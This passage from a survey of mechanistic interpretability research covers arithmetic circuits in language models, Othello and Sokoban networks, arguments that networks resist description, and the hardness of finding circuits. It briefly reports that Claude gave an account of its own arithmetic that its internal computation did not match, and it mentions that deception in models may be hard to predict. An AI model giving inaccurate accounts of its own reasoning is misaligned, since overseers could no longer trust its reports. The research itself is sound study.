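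Within those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to get the right answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two inputs and found simple patterns in most of the plots. For instance, one neuron in layer 24 is strongly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Others respond when an input is even or falls within a certain range. Many of these neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, while others pass information to later layers.

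An automatic procedure then sorted the neurons into types of heuristic. A neuron belonged to a type if its most strongly activating prompts overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the prompts that the heuristic should cover. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons fitted at least one type.

A simplified version of 226 − 68 shows how such rules add up. The first rule below comes from the neuron in layer 24, and the other three are invented. Each rule gives one point to every answer it favours.

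- The result lies between 150 and 180, so the numbers from 150 to 180 get a point.
- The result lies between 130 and 160, so the numbers from 130 to 160 get a point.
- Both inputs are even, so all even numbers get a point.
- The inputs end in 6 and 8, so all numbers ending in 8 get a point.

The right answer, 158, gets four points, and no other number gets more than three. Without the rule about last digits, 158 would tie with the other even numbers from 150 to 160. Removing the rule about even inputs would not change the answer, because every number that ends in 8 is even.

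The real model also lost only some of its accuracy when Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one type. On the prompts that the type covered, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other prompts. They also removed neurons from several types at once, choosing the types that applied to each prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from types that didn't apply.

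On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics does not explain its mistakes. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong. Published training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B show that the heuristics built up gradually, with no sudden change like grokking and no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

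Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. Their evidence that neurons respond in simple patterns is good, but their evidence against an algorithm is weaker. A neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if its inputs already amount to a rough subtraction, so some of the calculation must happen before the heuristic applies. The neurons of a Clock network also respond in simple patterns, and removing them would presumably reduce accuracy most on the inputs that activate them. These experiments therefore can't distinguish a set of independent rules from the parts of a more systematic algorithm.

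### Addition on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They reached almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that all three models add numbers with a form of the Clock algorithm.

They found that a model's activations for a number *a* are close to a combination of nine quantities. One is *a* itself, and the other eight are cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first gives a line, and each T gives a circle on which the numbers repeat after T steps. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

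In the sum 36 + 59, 36 lies at 216° on the circle of ten and 59 lies at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of 100, the angles are about 130° and 212°, and their total of 342° is the position of 95. This circle alone could give the whole answer, but the others help to separate 95 from its neighbours, as the extra frequencies do in modular addition.

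Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with the fitted helix and recovered most of the effect of the real activations (7.2 against 8.3 on their scale). A polynomial fit recovered only 3.1. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

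However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the Clock's trigonometric formulas for this step. Because the step is central to the algorithm and wasn't isolated, the evidence mainly concerns how the model represents the inputs and the sum. They also acknowledge that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble".

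### Two paths to one answer

A third description comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Circuit Tracing* introduces its method, which replaces a model's MLP layers with more interpretable components trained to imitate them. Researchers can then draw a graph of which features influence which others on a given prompt.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum's rough size, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

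The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is a memorised sum, like a line in a child's addition table. It is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal, it helped to predict the year 1995, apparently because 1995 is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

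When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph showed no such procedure, so a model's explanation of its arithmetic is poor evidence about its mechanism. The graph has limits too, because it represents a substitute for part of the model and covers only one prompt.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat such parallel mechanisms as a reason to think that any understanding these models have differs radically from a person's.

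### Do these accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement disappears at the level of single neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation rises and falls once every ten sums, peaking at sums that end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the circle of ten, while Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic about last digits. A neuron that reads the circle of 100 would look like a heuristic about the range of the result. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also look much like a small circle and a large one.

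The accounts still differ about how the neurons are organised. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron contributes independently to the scores of possible answers, whereas in the trigonometric account, neurons with the same period together produce an angle that represents the sum.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this point so far. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve, where it could have moved six places round from August. Copying the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into another question about months often made the model answer "February", and copying them in the other direction often made it answer 14. Finding a neat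 shape in a model's activations therefore doesn't guarantee that the model calculates with it.

Most of the addition in one important layer depends on 28 neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting the rest of the layer to zero instead cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

Each of these neurons looks like a heuristic by itself. For example, one is active when an even number is added to an odd number. But each neuron also pushes in a particular direction on its group's circle, and the pushes within a group add up to the angle of the sum. This resembles how neurons jointly double an angle in modular addition.

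For addition in this model, the heuristics and the trigonometry seem to describe the same neurons at different levels, but the match isn't perfect. When Feucht and colleagues tried to change the model's answers by altering the angles, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests that the model also uses other information. They studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February.

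*Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives a reason to expect different findings from different models. It reports that, in models that learn addition from scratch, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether circles appear. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to calculate each one modulo 1,000, which produces circles. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which representation appears depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark all worked with single-token answers.

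*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives another description, in which models work digit by digit. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), separate circuits handle the units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a number such as 347 as one token.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests whether heuristics or an exact rule better explains how models compare quantities with units. It measures how well each explanation predicts a model's answers and the effects of interventions. The paper favours heuristics, but acknowledges that its methods cannot rule out exact computation and that one model may contain both.

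### Longer sums and borderline carries

Sums with many digits are a better test of what happens as problems grow. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs the carry from the columns to the right before it has written them.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how the model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that it estimates a "carry potential", a continuous quantity whose whole-number part is the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The potential for the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the hundreds digit of 651.

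A small error in the estimate doesn't change the carry when the potential is 1.51, but at 0.98 it could turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. If the proposal is right, mistakes should cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, and Wen and colleagues found that they do. The procedure combines an exact rule for each column with a rough estimate of everything to its right.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found similar mistakes in larger models from 2024 and 2025. They asked the models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers got longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or from getting a carry wrong when a column added up to 9 or 10, where the carry potential is close to 1. These two mistakes explained 87.9 per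 cent of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

These errors make memorisation and simple interpolation unlikely, since neither would produce answers so close to correct for numbers this long. They look more like the result of column addition with some unreliable steps. Still, the answers alone don't show whether these larger models estimate carries as Qwen3-4B seems to.

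### Othello: a board model and many local rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. If a new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, the enclosed discs change colour. Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer to predict which moves would be legal next, giving it lists of moves but no picture of the board.

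They could then read the state of the board from the network's activations. The network represents each square as empty, belonging to the player whose turn it is, or belonging to the opponent. When the researchers edited this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match.

In 2024, researchers who examined the network's neurons found that it updates the board using many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. One rule might apply only when a player has just moved at A4, the opponent holds B4 and C4, and the player already holds D4. A programmer would instead write a short loop that starts from the new disc, looks in each of the eight directions, passes over any opposing discs, and turns them over if there is a friendly disc at the end. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains one short algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only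 the rules.

This is consistent with the discovery of the internal board, because the board is a representation and the local rules are the procedure that updates it. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics alone can reliably predict legal moves in a board game, but they doubt that any arithmetic heuristic could cover every possible result.

A complete set of Othello rules would be manageable, because an eight-by-eight board has only about a thousand combinations of a new disc's position, a direction and a distance that could enclose opposing discs. A network with a rule for each combination would never make a mistake. However, it would need more rules to handle a ten-by-ten board, while the programmer's loop would work once the board size was changed.

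### Sokoban: a plan that spreads across the board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network trained on these puzzles represents its future moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of how the network constructs its plan.

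The network learned from rewards alone, without being programmed to plan. Its internal state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per board square. Many are "path channels", which represent moves in particular directions. A high value on one square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

The network builds a plan by marking possible moves next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two directions compete on the same square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

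To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the stored values of the 59 path channels, which cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they cleared the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box movements changed the network's next move to a chosen alternative 86.3 per cent of the time. They also found the extension rules in the weights, and the same structures in four other networks with different random starting points.

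The account has gaps, since Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 of the channels, and removing the channels outside the plan still did some damage. But it is much fuller than any account of a procedure in the Othello network. They describe the procedure as a planning-like algorithm, which seems fair, although it differs from textbook search. A standard search program might record the length of each path and choose the shortest. This network tends to take shorter paths because they usually connect first, and the researchers used this fact to make it take a longer one.

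The network trained on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension weights by 1.4. This is probably partly because it applies the same weights at every square, so a rule learned in one place works everywhere, whereas the Othello transformer had to learn its rules separately for different parts of the board.

Some evidence of planning also comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the engine Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

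### When a list of rules is an algorithm

One could argue that a large enough set of heuristics is an algorithm, because "check every rule, add up the points and choose the answer with the most" is a definite procedure that a computer could follow. On this view, Nikankin and colleagues discovered an unfamiliar algorithm for arithmetic.

This is correct in the broad sense of "algorithm", but in that sense a lookup table and any trained network are algorithms too. The dispute is about recognisable algorithms, and thousands of neuron patterns, some of which fit no known type, don't obviously amount to one.

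One way to distinguish an algorithm from a set of heuristics is to ask whether its description has to grow with the range of inputs. The instructions for column addition are the same length for three digits as for three hundred, while a list of rules about particular ranges gets longer as more ranges are covered. The Sokoban network does well by this standard, and the Othello rules do badly.

It also matters whether the network calculates an intermediate result that later steps use. If independent neurons each raised the scores of certain answers directly, there would be no single place where a researcher could change the sum. Feucht and colleagues found such a place. When they copied a sum from an arithmetic prompt, it could produce the corresponding month. The plan in the Sokoban network is a similar intermediate result.

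Removing neurons is less useful for settling this dispute, because performance declines gradually whether a bag of heuristics loses rules or a Clock loses some of its circles.

For arithmetic, the most convincing test would be whether the heuristics follow from something shorter. If we could predict from a few periods and angles which inputs activate each neuron and which answers it promotes, the bag of heuristics would have a short description, and it would be reasonable to call it an algorithm made of heuristics. General measures of complexity could also help. Beckmann and Queloz note that in networks that grok, these measures rise during memorisation and fall as the network starts to generalise, although a lower value doesn't identify the simpler method.

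The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B come close to passing this test for addition, so "arithmetic without algorithms" is probably too strong a description of how that model adds. But for multiplication and division, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix captured less of the relevant information than a generic statistical fit did, and for now a bag of heuristics is the better description of how these models multiply and divide.

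## What "uninterpretable" can mean, and the argument that learned computations resist description

The best available account of how Llama3-8B multiplies is a long list of heuristics. There may be a shorter account that nobody has found, or no shorter account may exist. People might call the model's multiplication "uninterpretable" in either case. The word has other meanings too, so it helps to separate its meanings before asking whether capable networks are uninterpretable in general.

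### Four things the word can mean

Some computations lack a description only because the tools are weak. For example, Zhong and colleagues could not explain how neurons double an angle in modular addition, but Yip and colleagues worked it out a year later with a better analysis of the same kind of network. Researchers can test for weak tools by trying them on a network whose procedure they already know, perhaps because they built it in. If the tools miss the known procedure, their failure on another network is weak evidence about that network.

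A computation might also depend on unfamiliar concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the concepts a model uses with those a person understands. A good explanation could teach people some of the concepts they lack. One example is the approximate coset, which researchers introduced to explain modular addition, since anyone who can follow clock arithmetic can learn it. Other concepts, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", might be impossible to translate into human terms.

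*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a way to test whether a concept is translatable. Researchers teach a language model a new word for a concept, ask the model to explain the word in English, and use the explanation in place of the word. Suppose the new word makes the model write in a style that the model explains as "short answers that leave out the reasons". If that explanation produces the same style, it probably captures the concept. A fuller test would also check whether people who read the explanation can predict what the model will write.

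A network could also have no description much shorter than itself. Imagine one that has memorised a random yes or no for each of a million inputs. Any description that reproduces its answers will almost certainly need about a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible tables of answers and fewer than 2^999,990 descriptions shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Finding a shorter program that gives the same answers would prove that a network has a shorter description, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists, because no general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest description, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

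Finally, a short description might exist but be infeasible to find. Suppose the million answers look random but come from a well-known cipher with a secret 128-bit key. The cipher's code and the key fit on a few pages and reproduce the whole table. Without the key, trying all 2^128 possibilities would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion keys a second. To judge how serious this problem is, researchers can plant short descriptions in networks of different sizes and measure how quickly the effort of finding them grows with network size.

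An outsider could not tell the network with the cipher's answers from the one with random answers. This matters below because people often treat a failure to find a short description as evidence that none exists.

### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that capable networks resist description in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

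1. Capable networks do complex tasks.
2. No short program can do these tasks.
3. A faithful description of a network must be about as long as what it describes.
4. People cannot use descriptions that long.

If all four are true, nobody will ever have a faithful and usable description of a capable network.

The first two steps draw on everyday experience. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because the choice depended on many small influences they never noticed. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Polanyi's paradox, "we know more than we can tell". They also quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

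Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so the model is at least a billion times larger. If such a short explanation were enough, they reason, engineers could probably replace the model with something far simpler and more efficient.

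The first step is plausible for a model as a whole, though not for everything it does, since a model that writes legal briefs also does simple tasks such as adding two-digit numbers. The second is harder to establish. Hinton's remark is evidence that nobody has found simple rules for recognising pedestrians, but such rules could exist and be very hard to find.

File size is a poor guide to the length of the shortest program. A network that adds modulo 113 has many thousands of weights, but its method fits on a page. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, so part of those terabytes must be unnecessary. This weakens the argument from size, but a model that shrank from a terabyte to a gigabyte would still be a million times longer than their paragraph and far too long for a person to read.

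### Describing how a network learns

A short description can also explain how a network is trained without explaining what it learned. In 2019, the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, which contain knowledge about many kinds of object and are much harder to understand than the code. Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that brains are similar, so neuroscientists might do better to study the rules of development and learning than the connections these rules produce.

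On this view, someone could understand a network by understanding how it learns, even if the finished weights had no readable explanation. This is useful for purposes such as predicting which kinds of task a network can learn, but less useful for finding out what a particular network has learned. Nobody could tell from a training script for modular addition that the network would learn the Clock, or which frequencies it would use.

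The example also shows that a short description can be useless as an explanation. The script can generate every sum it needs, so the script and the random seed for the starting weights determine the finished network, at least on identical hardware. The network therefore has a very short description in the strict sense of Kolmogorov complexity, but that description contains nothing about angles or circles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but no easier to understand.

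Even this kind of description is long for a language model, because the recipe for its weights includes the training data, which usually takes up more space than the weights.

### Partial and layered descriptions

The third step of the argument is true of a description that has to reproduce everything a network does, but most people who study a network want to know something more limited. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim they call Dmitry's Koan: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Steering a model away from flattery may require knowing about only one direction in its activations, while guaranteeing that it will never flatter anyone requires knowing a great deal more.

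A description can also be short for one part of a system and long for another. An encyclopedia has no short summary that preserves all its facts, but a reader can learn in a minute that the entries are in alphabetical order and refer to one another. A language model probably uses much of its capacity to store facts like these. A good description might explain in a few paragraphs how the model looks up a fact, and leave the facts to a very long appendix. This would work only if the model's methods are reasonably separate from its contents, which researchers have to find out by studying models.

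Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a shortened description loses the long tail of unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that explaining things leads learners to search for general patterns, which can make them overlook exceptions. Kästner and Crook object to partial explanations for another reason. They argue that a divide-and-conquer approach fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires this understanding.

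These replies count against relying on a partial description for a guarantee, but partial descriptions can still be useful. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists study without following each molecule. They recommend representation engineering, a method that identifies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, and report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. A description of these patterns is much shorter than the weights and omits nearly all the detail. They think that explanations built up from neurons and circuits will fail but that higher-level descriptions can succeed, which is a narrower conclusion than the four steps suggest.

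### Long descriptions and machines that search them

The fourth step is true if using a description means reading all of it. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need over a thousand years to read a terabyte of plain text. But people use many documents, such as maps and legal codes, without reading them in full, by looking up the part they need. If a network's behaviour came from a million heuristics, a program could find the twenty that mattered for one decision and show them to a person.

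A long description helps only if it is organised around questions that people ask. A network's weights are already a complete description that a machine can read, and a program can trace every multiplication that led to an answer. The trace is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't explain why a manipulative prompt worked on the model. A useful description would group those multiplications into parts with roles that a person could check. Wu and colleagues' accuracy proofs for group multiplication are a small example of a machine using an explanation.

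The linguist Christopher Potts responds to the whole line of argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He considers the claim that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them do too, until the explanations are useless. He replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than organisms, whose complexity doesn't deter biologists. Potts grants that current approaches may not be enough, and treats the doubts as a reason to look for better ones.

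His comparison is a good reason to expect better tools to help. A researcher can repeat an experiment on a network exactly and change any activation, which no biologist can do with a brain. However, a closed, deterministic system can still lack a short description, as the table of random answers does. Even one with a very short description can be hard to predict.

### Computational irreducibility

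The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its result always takes about as much work as the process itself. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes his definition and applies it to neural networks. An idealised pendulum is reducible, because a formula gives its position an hour from now without the need to calculate the swings in between.

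Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, which produces rows of ones and zeros. Each new cell depends on the three cells above it. If the left one is 0, the new cell is 1 when at least one of the other two is 1. If the left one is 1, the new cell is 1 only when both of the others are 0. Starting from a single 1 surrounded by zeros, the next four rows are 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. Wolfram conjectured that there is no real shortcut for computing the middle cell of a distant row.

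In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that trained systems work in much the same way. He built very simple systems from rules like this one and trained them by random mutation. They learned their tasks, but the solutions looked complicated and followed no visible plan. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. In his view, a detailed account of a trained system will usually end by saying that the process "happens to work". He also thinks that restricting training to understandable processes would take away much of its power.

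This picture helps explain why training might produce messy solutions, but the evidence for it is limited. Wolfram expects the processes in his models to be irreducible but does not prove it, and his models are much simpler than practical networks. The modular-addition networks are a clear exception to any general rule, because training produced solutions that people can describe clearly.

An irreducible computation can still have a short description. Rule 30 can be described in a few sentences, even though its distant rows are hard to predict. A network's irreducibility would hardly matter for a single input, because anyone can run the network and see the answer. It would matter for general questions, such as whether any of the trillions of untried inputs would make the model behave dangerously.

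An irreducible process can have parts that are easy to predict. In Rule 30, every row from 11001 onwards begins with 110, and proving this from the rule takes only a few lines. Wolfram calls such regularities "pockets of computational reducibility" and says that every irreducible system contains them. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict that it will win. Wolfram acknowledges that it is an open question whether the predictable parts of a trained network are the ones people care about. A chess program's victory is easy to predict because the program was trained to win, but deception in a language model may not be as regular.

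### Word suppression in Llama-2

The best-known experimental evidence for irreducibility in a language model comes from *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested Llama-2 chat models that were told to complete a factual statement with one word but never to say a certain forbidden word. For example, a model had to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" without saying "California". Forbidding the right answer reduced the odds of the model giving it more than a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one.

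A programmer could block a forbidden word in one line of code by removing it from the list of possible answers. The smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, used many parts to do it. Wang and colleagues divided the model into 1,057 components and found that 35 of them (28 attention heads and seven MLP layers) were enough to produce the full effect.

The heads worked in different ways. On average, the ten most important put about 20 per cent of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with less than 1 per cent for the other heads. But one head among the 35 put only 0.04 per cent there, while a head outside the group put more attention there and tended more strongly to suppress words. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what determined where even one of the heads attended.

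They found that some heads followed faulty rules. One often attended to "California" whether or not it was forbidden, and the suppressing heads tended to push down whatever they attended to. This suggested a way to make the model suppress a permitted answer. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model gave "California" a probability of 96.3 per cent. When the researchers added to the prompt that the assistant was "from California", the probability fell to 17.7 per cent and the model's top answer became "San Francisco".

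Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's mechanisms are closer to messy heuristics than to simple algorithms. They ask whether sufficiently capable behaviour might be "doomed to be computationally irreducible". Their result is a problem for the argument from complexity, because a very short program can do the task, so the task's difficulty can't explain the mess. The result fits better with Wolfram's view that training keeps whatever works.

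The experiment is weak evidence, though, that the mechanism has no short description. Wang and colleagues say they put in a moderate amount of effort and left the seven MLP layers for later. Weak tools may also explain the difficulty, since they suggest that they may have divided the model up in the wrong way. They compare this to translating a compiled program into a language other than the one its programmer used.

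Their partial account was useful because it led them to a failure that nobody would have guessed from the model's ordinary behaviour. The number of important components did not grow with the model, as there were 36 in the version with 13 billion parameters and 34 in the version with 70 billion. The researchers found no way to cause a similar failure in the largest version, though they didn't search very hard. One possibility they raise is that stronger models have cleaner mechanisms for this task, but results from 2023 can't settle the question for current models.

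### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit for some task, finding it could be too hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with network size. They consider networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons. Every transformer also contains such layers.

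One problem that Adolfi and colleagues study starts with a network, an input and a number u. The task is to find a set of at most u neurons that produces the network's answer to that input on its own, or report that there isn't one. A network of 100 neurons has 2^100 sets of neurons, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A cleverer method might avoid most of the checks, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

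The problem stays hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem moves into a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the network's answer is also hard, and so is the corresponding problem for patching.

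Other useful problems are easy. Researchers can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. They can also check whether a behaviour survives when they remove every possible combination of neurons from a small group, one combination at a time. A group of ten has only 1,024 combinations, however large the rest of the network is.

Adolfi and colleagues also define an easier target, the quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. The basic method is to remove neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. A network of 1,000 neurons needs at most 1,000 removals. But the circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need, and removing neurons in a different order can give a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automatic method, which removes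 one component at a time if the effect is small, solves this easier problem. They think this explains why such methods give interesting results but often disagree or include unnecessary parts.

The hardness results concern the worst case. They prove that small circuits are hard to find in some networks, but not that training produces such networks. Many NP-complete problems are manageable in practice. SAT solvers, for example, can often handle large instances of an NP-complete logic problem, and researchers can translate the one-input version of circuit discovery into that problem.

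Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite experiments in which automatic methods returned circuits that were unfaithful or larger than necessary. These failures are some evidence that the problem is hard in practice, but poor methods would also fail on easy cases. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by hiding circuits of known size in trained networks and testing how well the methods recover them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues work on the guarantees that automatic methods can offer.

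The results also cover only searches through sets of neurons. Nanda and colleagues found the Clock by noticing wave patterns in the network, forming a hypothesis and testing it. A good guess can avoid a hopeless brute-force search, although nobody can count on having one. Even after a successful search, someone still has to explain the circuit. Wang and colleagues had narrowed Llama-2's word suppression down to 35 components before they got stuck.

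### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that usable explanations exist the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It applies to intelligences that contain "implicit explanatory knowledge" and belong to a certain class of complexity, which they leave for others to define. In the strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, and in the weak form, most of its important behaviour. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

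They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, and they explicitly offer no argument that it is. The weak form does seem necessary for explaining most of what a network does. Researchers who only want to detect or prevent a few kinds of behaviour could succeed without it, provided that those behaviours are among the understandable ones.

The principle resembles an idea of the physicist David Deutsch, who draws on the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any sufficiently general intelligence can likewise understand any other. But simulating something doesn't require understanding it. A person with enough paper and time could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still not know why it produced one word rather than another.

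The principle concerns whether explanations exist, so it could be true and the field could still fail. An explanation that people could understand might be as hard to find as the key to a cipher. The results on circuit discovery concern how hard it is to find explanations.

One important behaviour that nobody could ever understand would refute the strong form, but it would be hard to show that a behaviour meets this description. The network with a million random answers would not count, because it has memorised its answers and contains no explanatory knowledge. Defenders could dismiss other cases as unimportant, so researchers would have to agree beforehand on which behaviours matter and which networks have learned more than a lookup table.

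A mathematical refutation based on length faces another obstacle. Gregory Chaitin proved that with any fixed, consistent set of axioms, nobody can prove that a particular object's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a certain limit. For the usual axioms of mathematics, this limit is tiny compared with the size of a language model, so nobody could use them to prove that a particular terabyte of weights has no exact description shorter than, say, a gigabyte.

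Evidence against the weak form would therefore have to come mainly from experiments. Researchers could choose a range of important behaviours and decide how much of each an explanation must cover. They could then give people the best available explanations and search tools, and ask them to predict the effects of new interventions on the network. The weak form would look doubtful if people failed on most of the behaviours but succeeded, with the same tools, on networks of similar size and difficulty whose procedures were known.

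The comparison with known procedures is essential, because without it the failures might only reflect weak tools. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointing results since 2015 has no such comparison. The experiment should also include small models, since researchers have yet to explain some networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

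## What a full explanation would require: models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Some of the smallest networks that researchers have tried and failed to explain fully are in *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to check whether AI systems are safe, trained them on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Its researchers think they more or less fully understand a model with 32 parameters, but they do not fully understand the next largest they have seriously worked on, which has 432.

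Accounts of how a network does modular addition describe its steps and variables. The center instead defines an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss, the error score that training reduces. In practice, its researchers usually estimate accuracy, which is closely related to loss.

### Estimating accuracy without running the model

A mechanistic estimate is calculated from a model's weights, without running the model on sample inputs. For example, a single neuron might have weights 3 and 4 and two inputs drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum then also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron turns negative sums into zero, and a standard formula gives its average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Sampling would instead mean running the neuron on thousands of random inputs and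 averaging the outputs.

Sampling assumes that untested inputs resemble the tested ones, which a mechanistic estimate is not allowed to assume. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network for which a rough argument suggests an average output of 0, but which outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. If there are about a million possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator should raise its estimate only to 0.0001, because the hundred tested inputs add only that much to the average. It can go higher only if something in the network's structure explains why the other inputs should also give 1.

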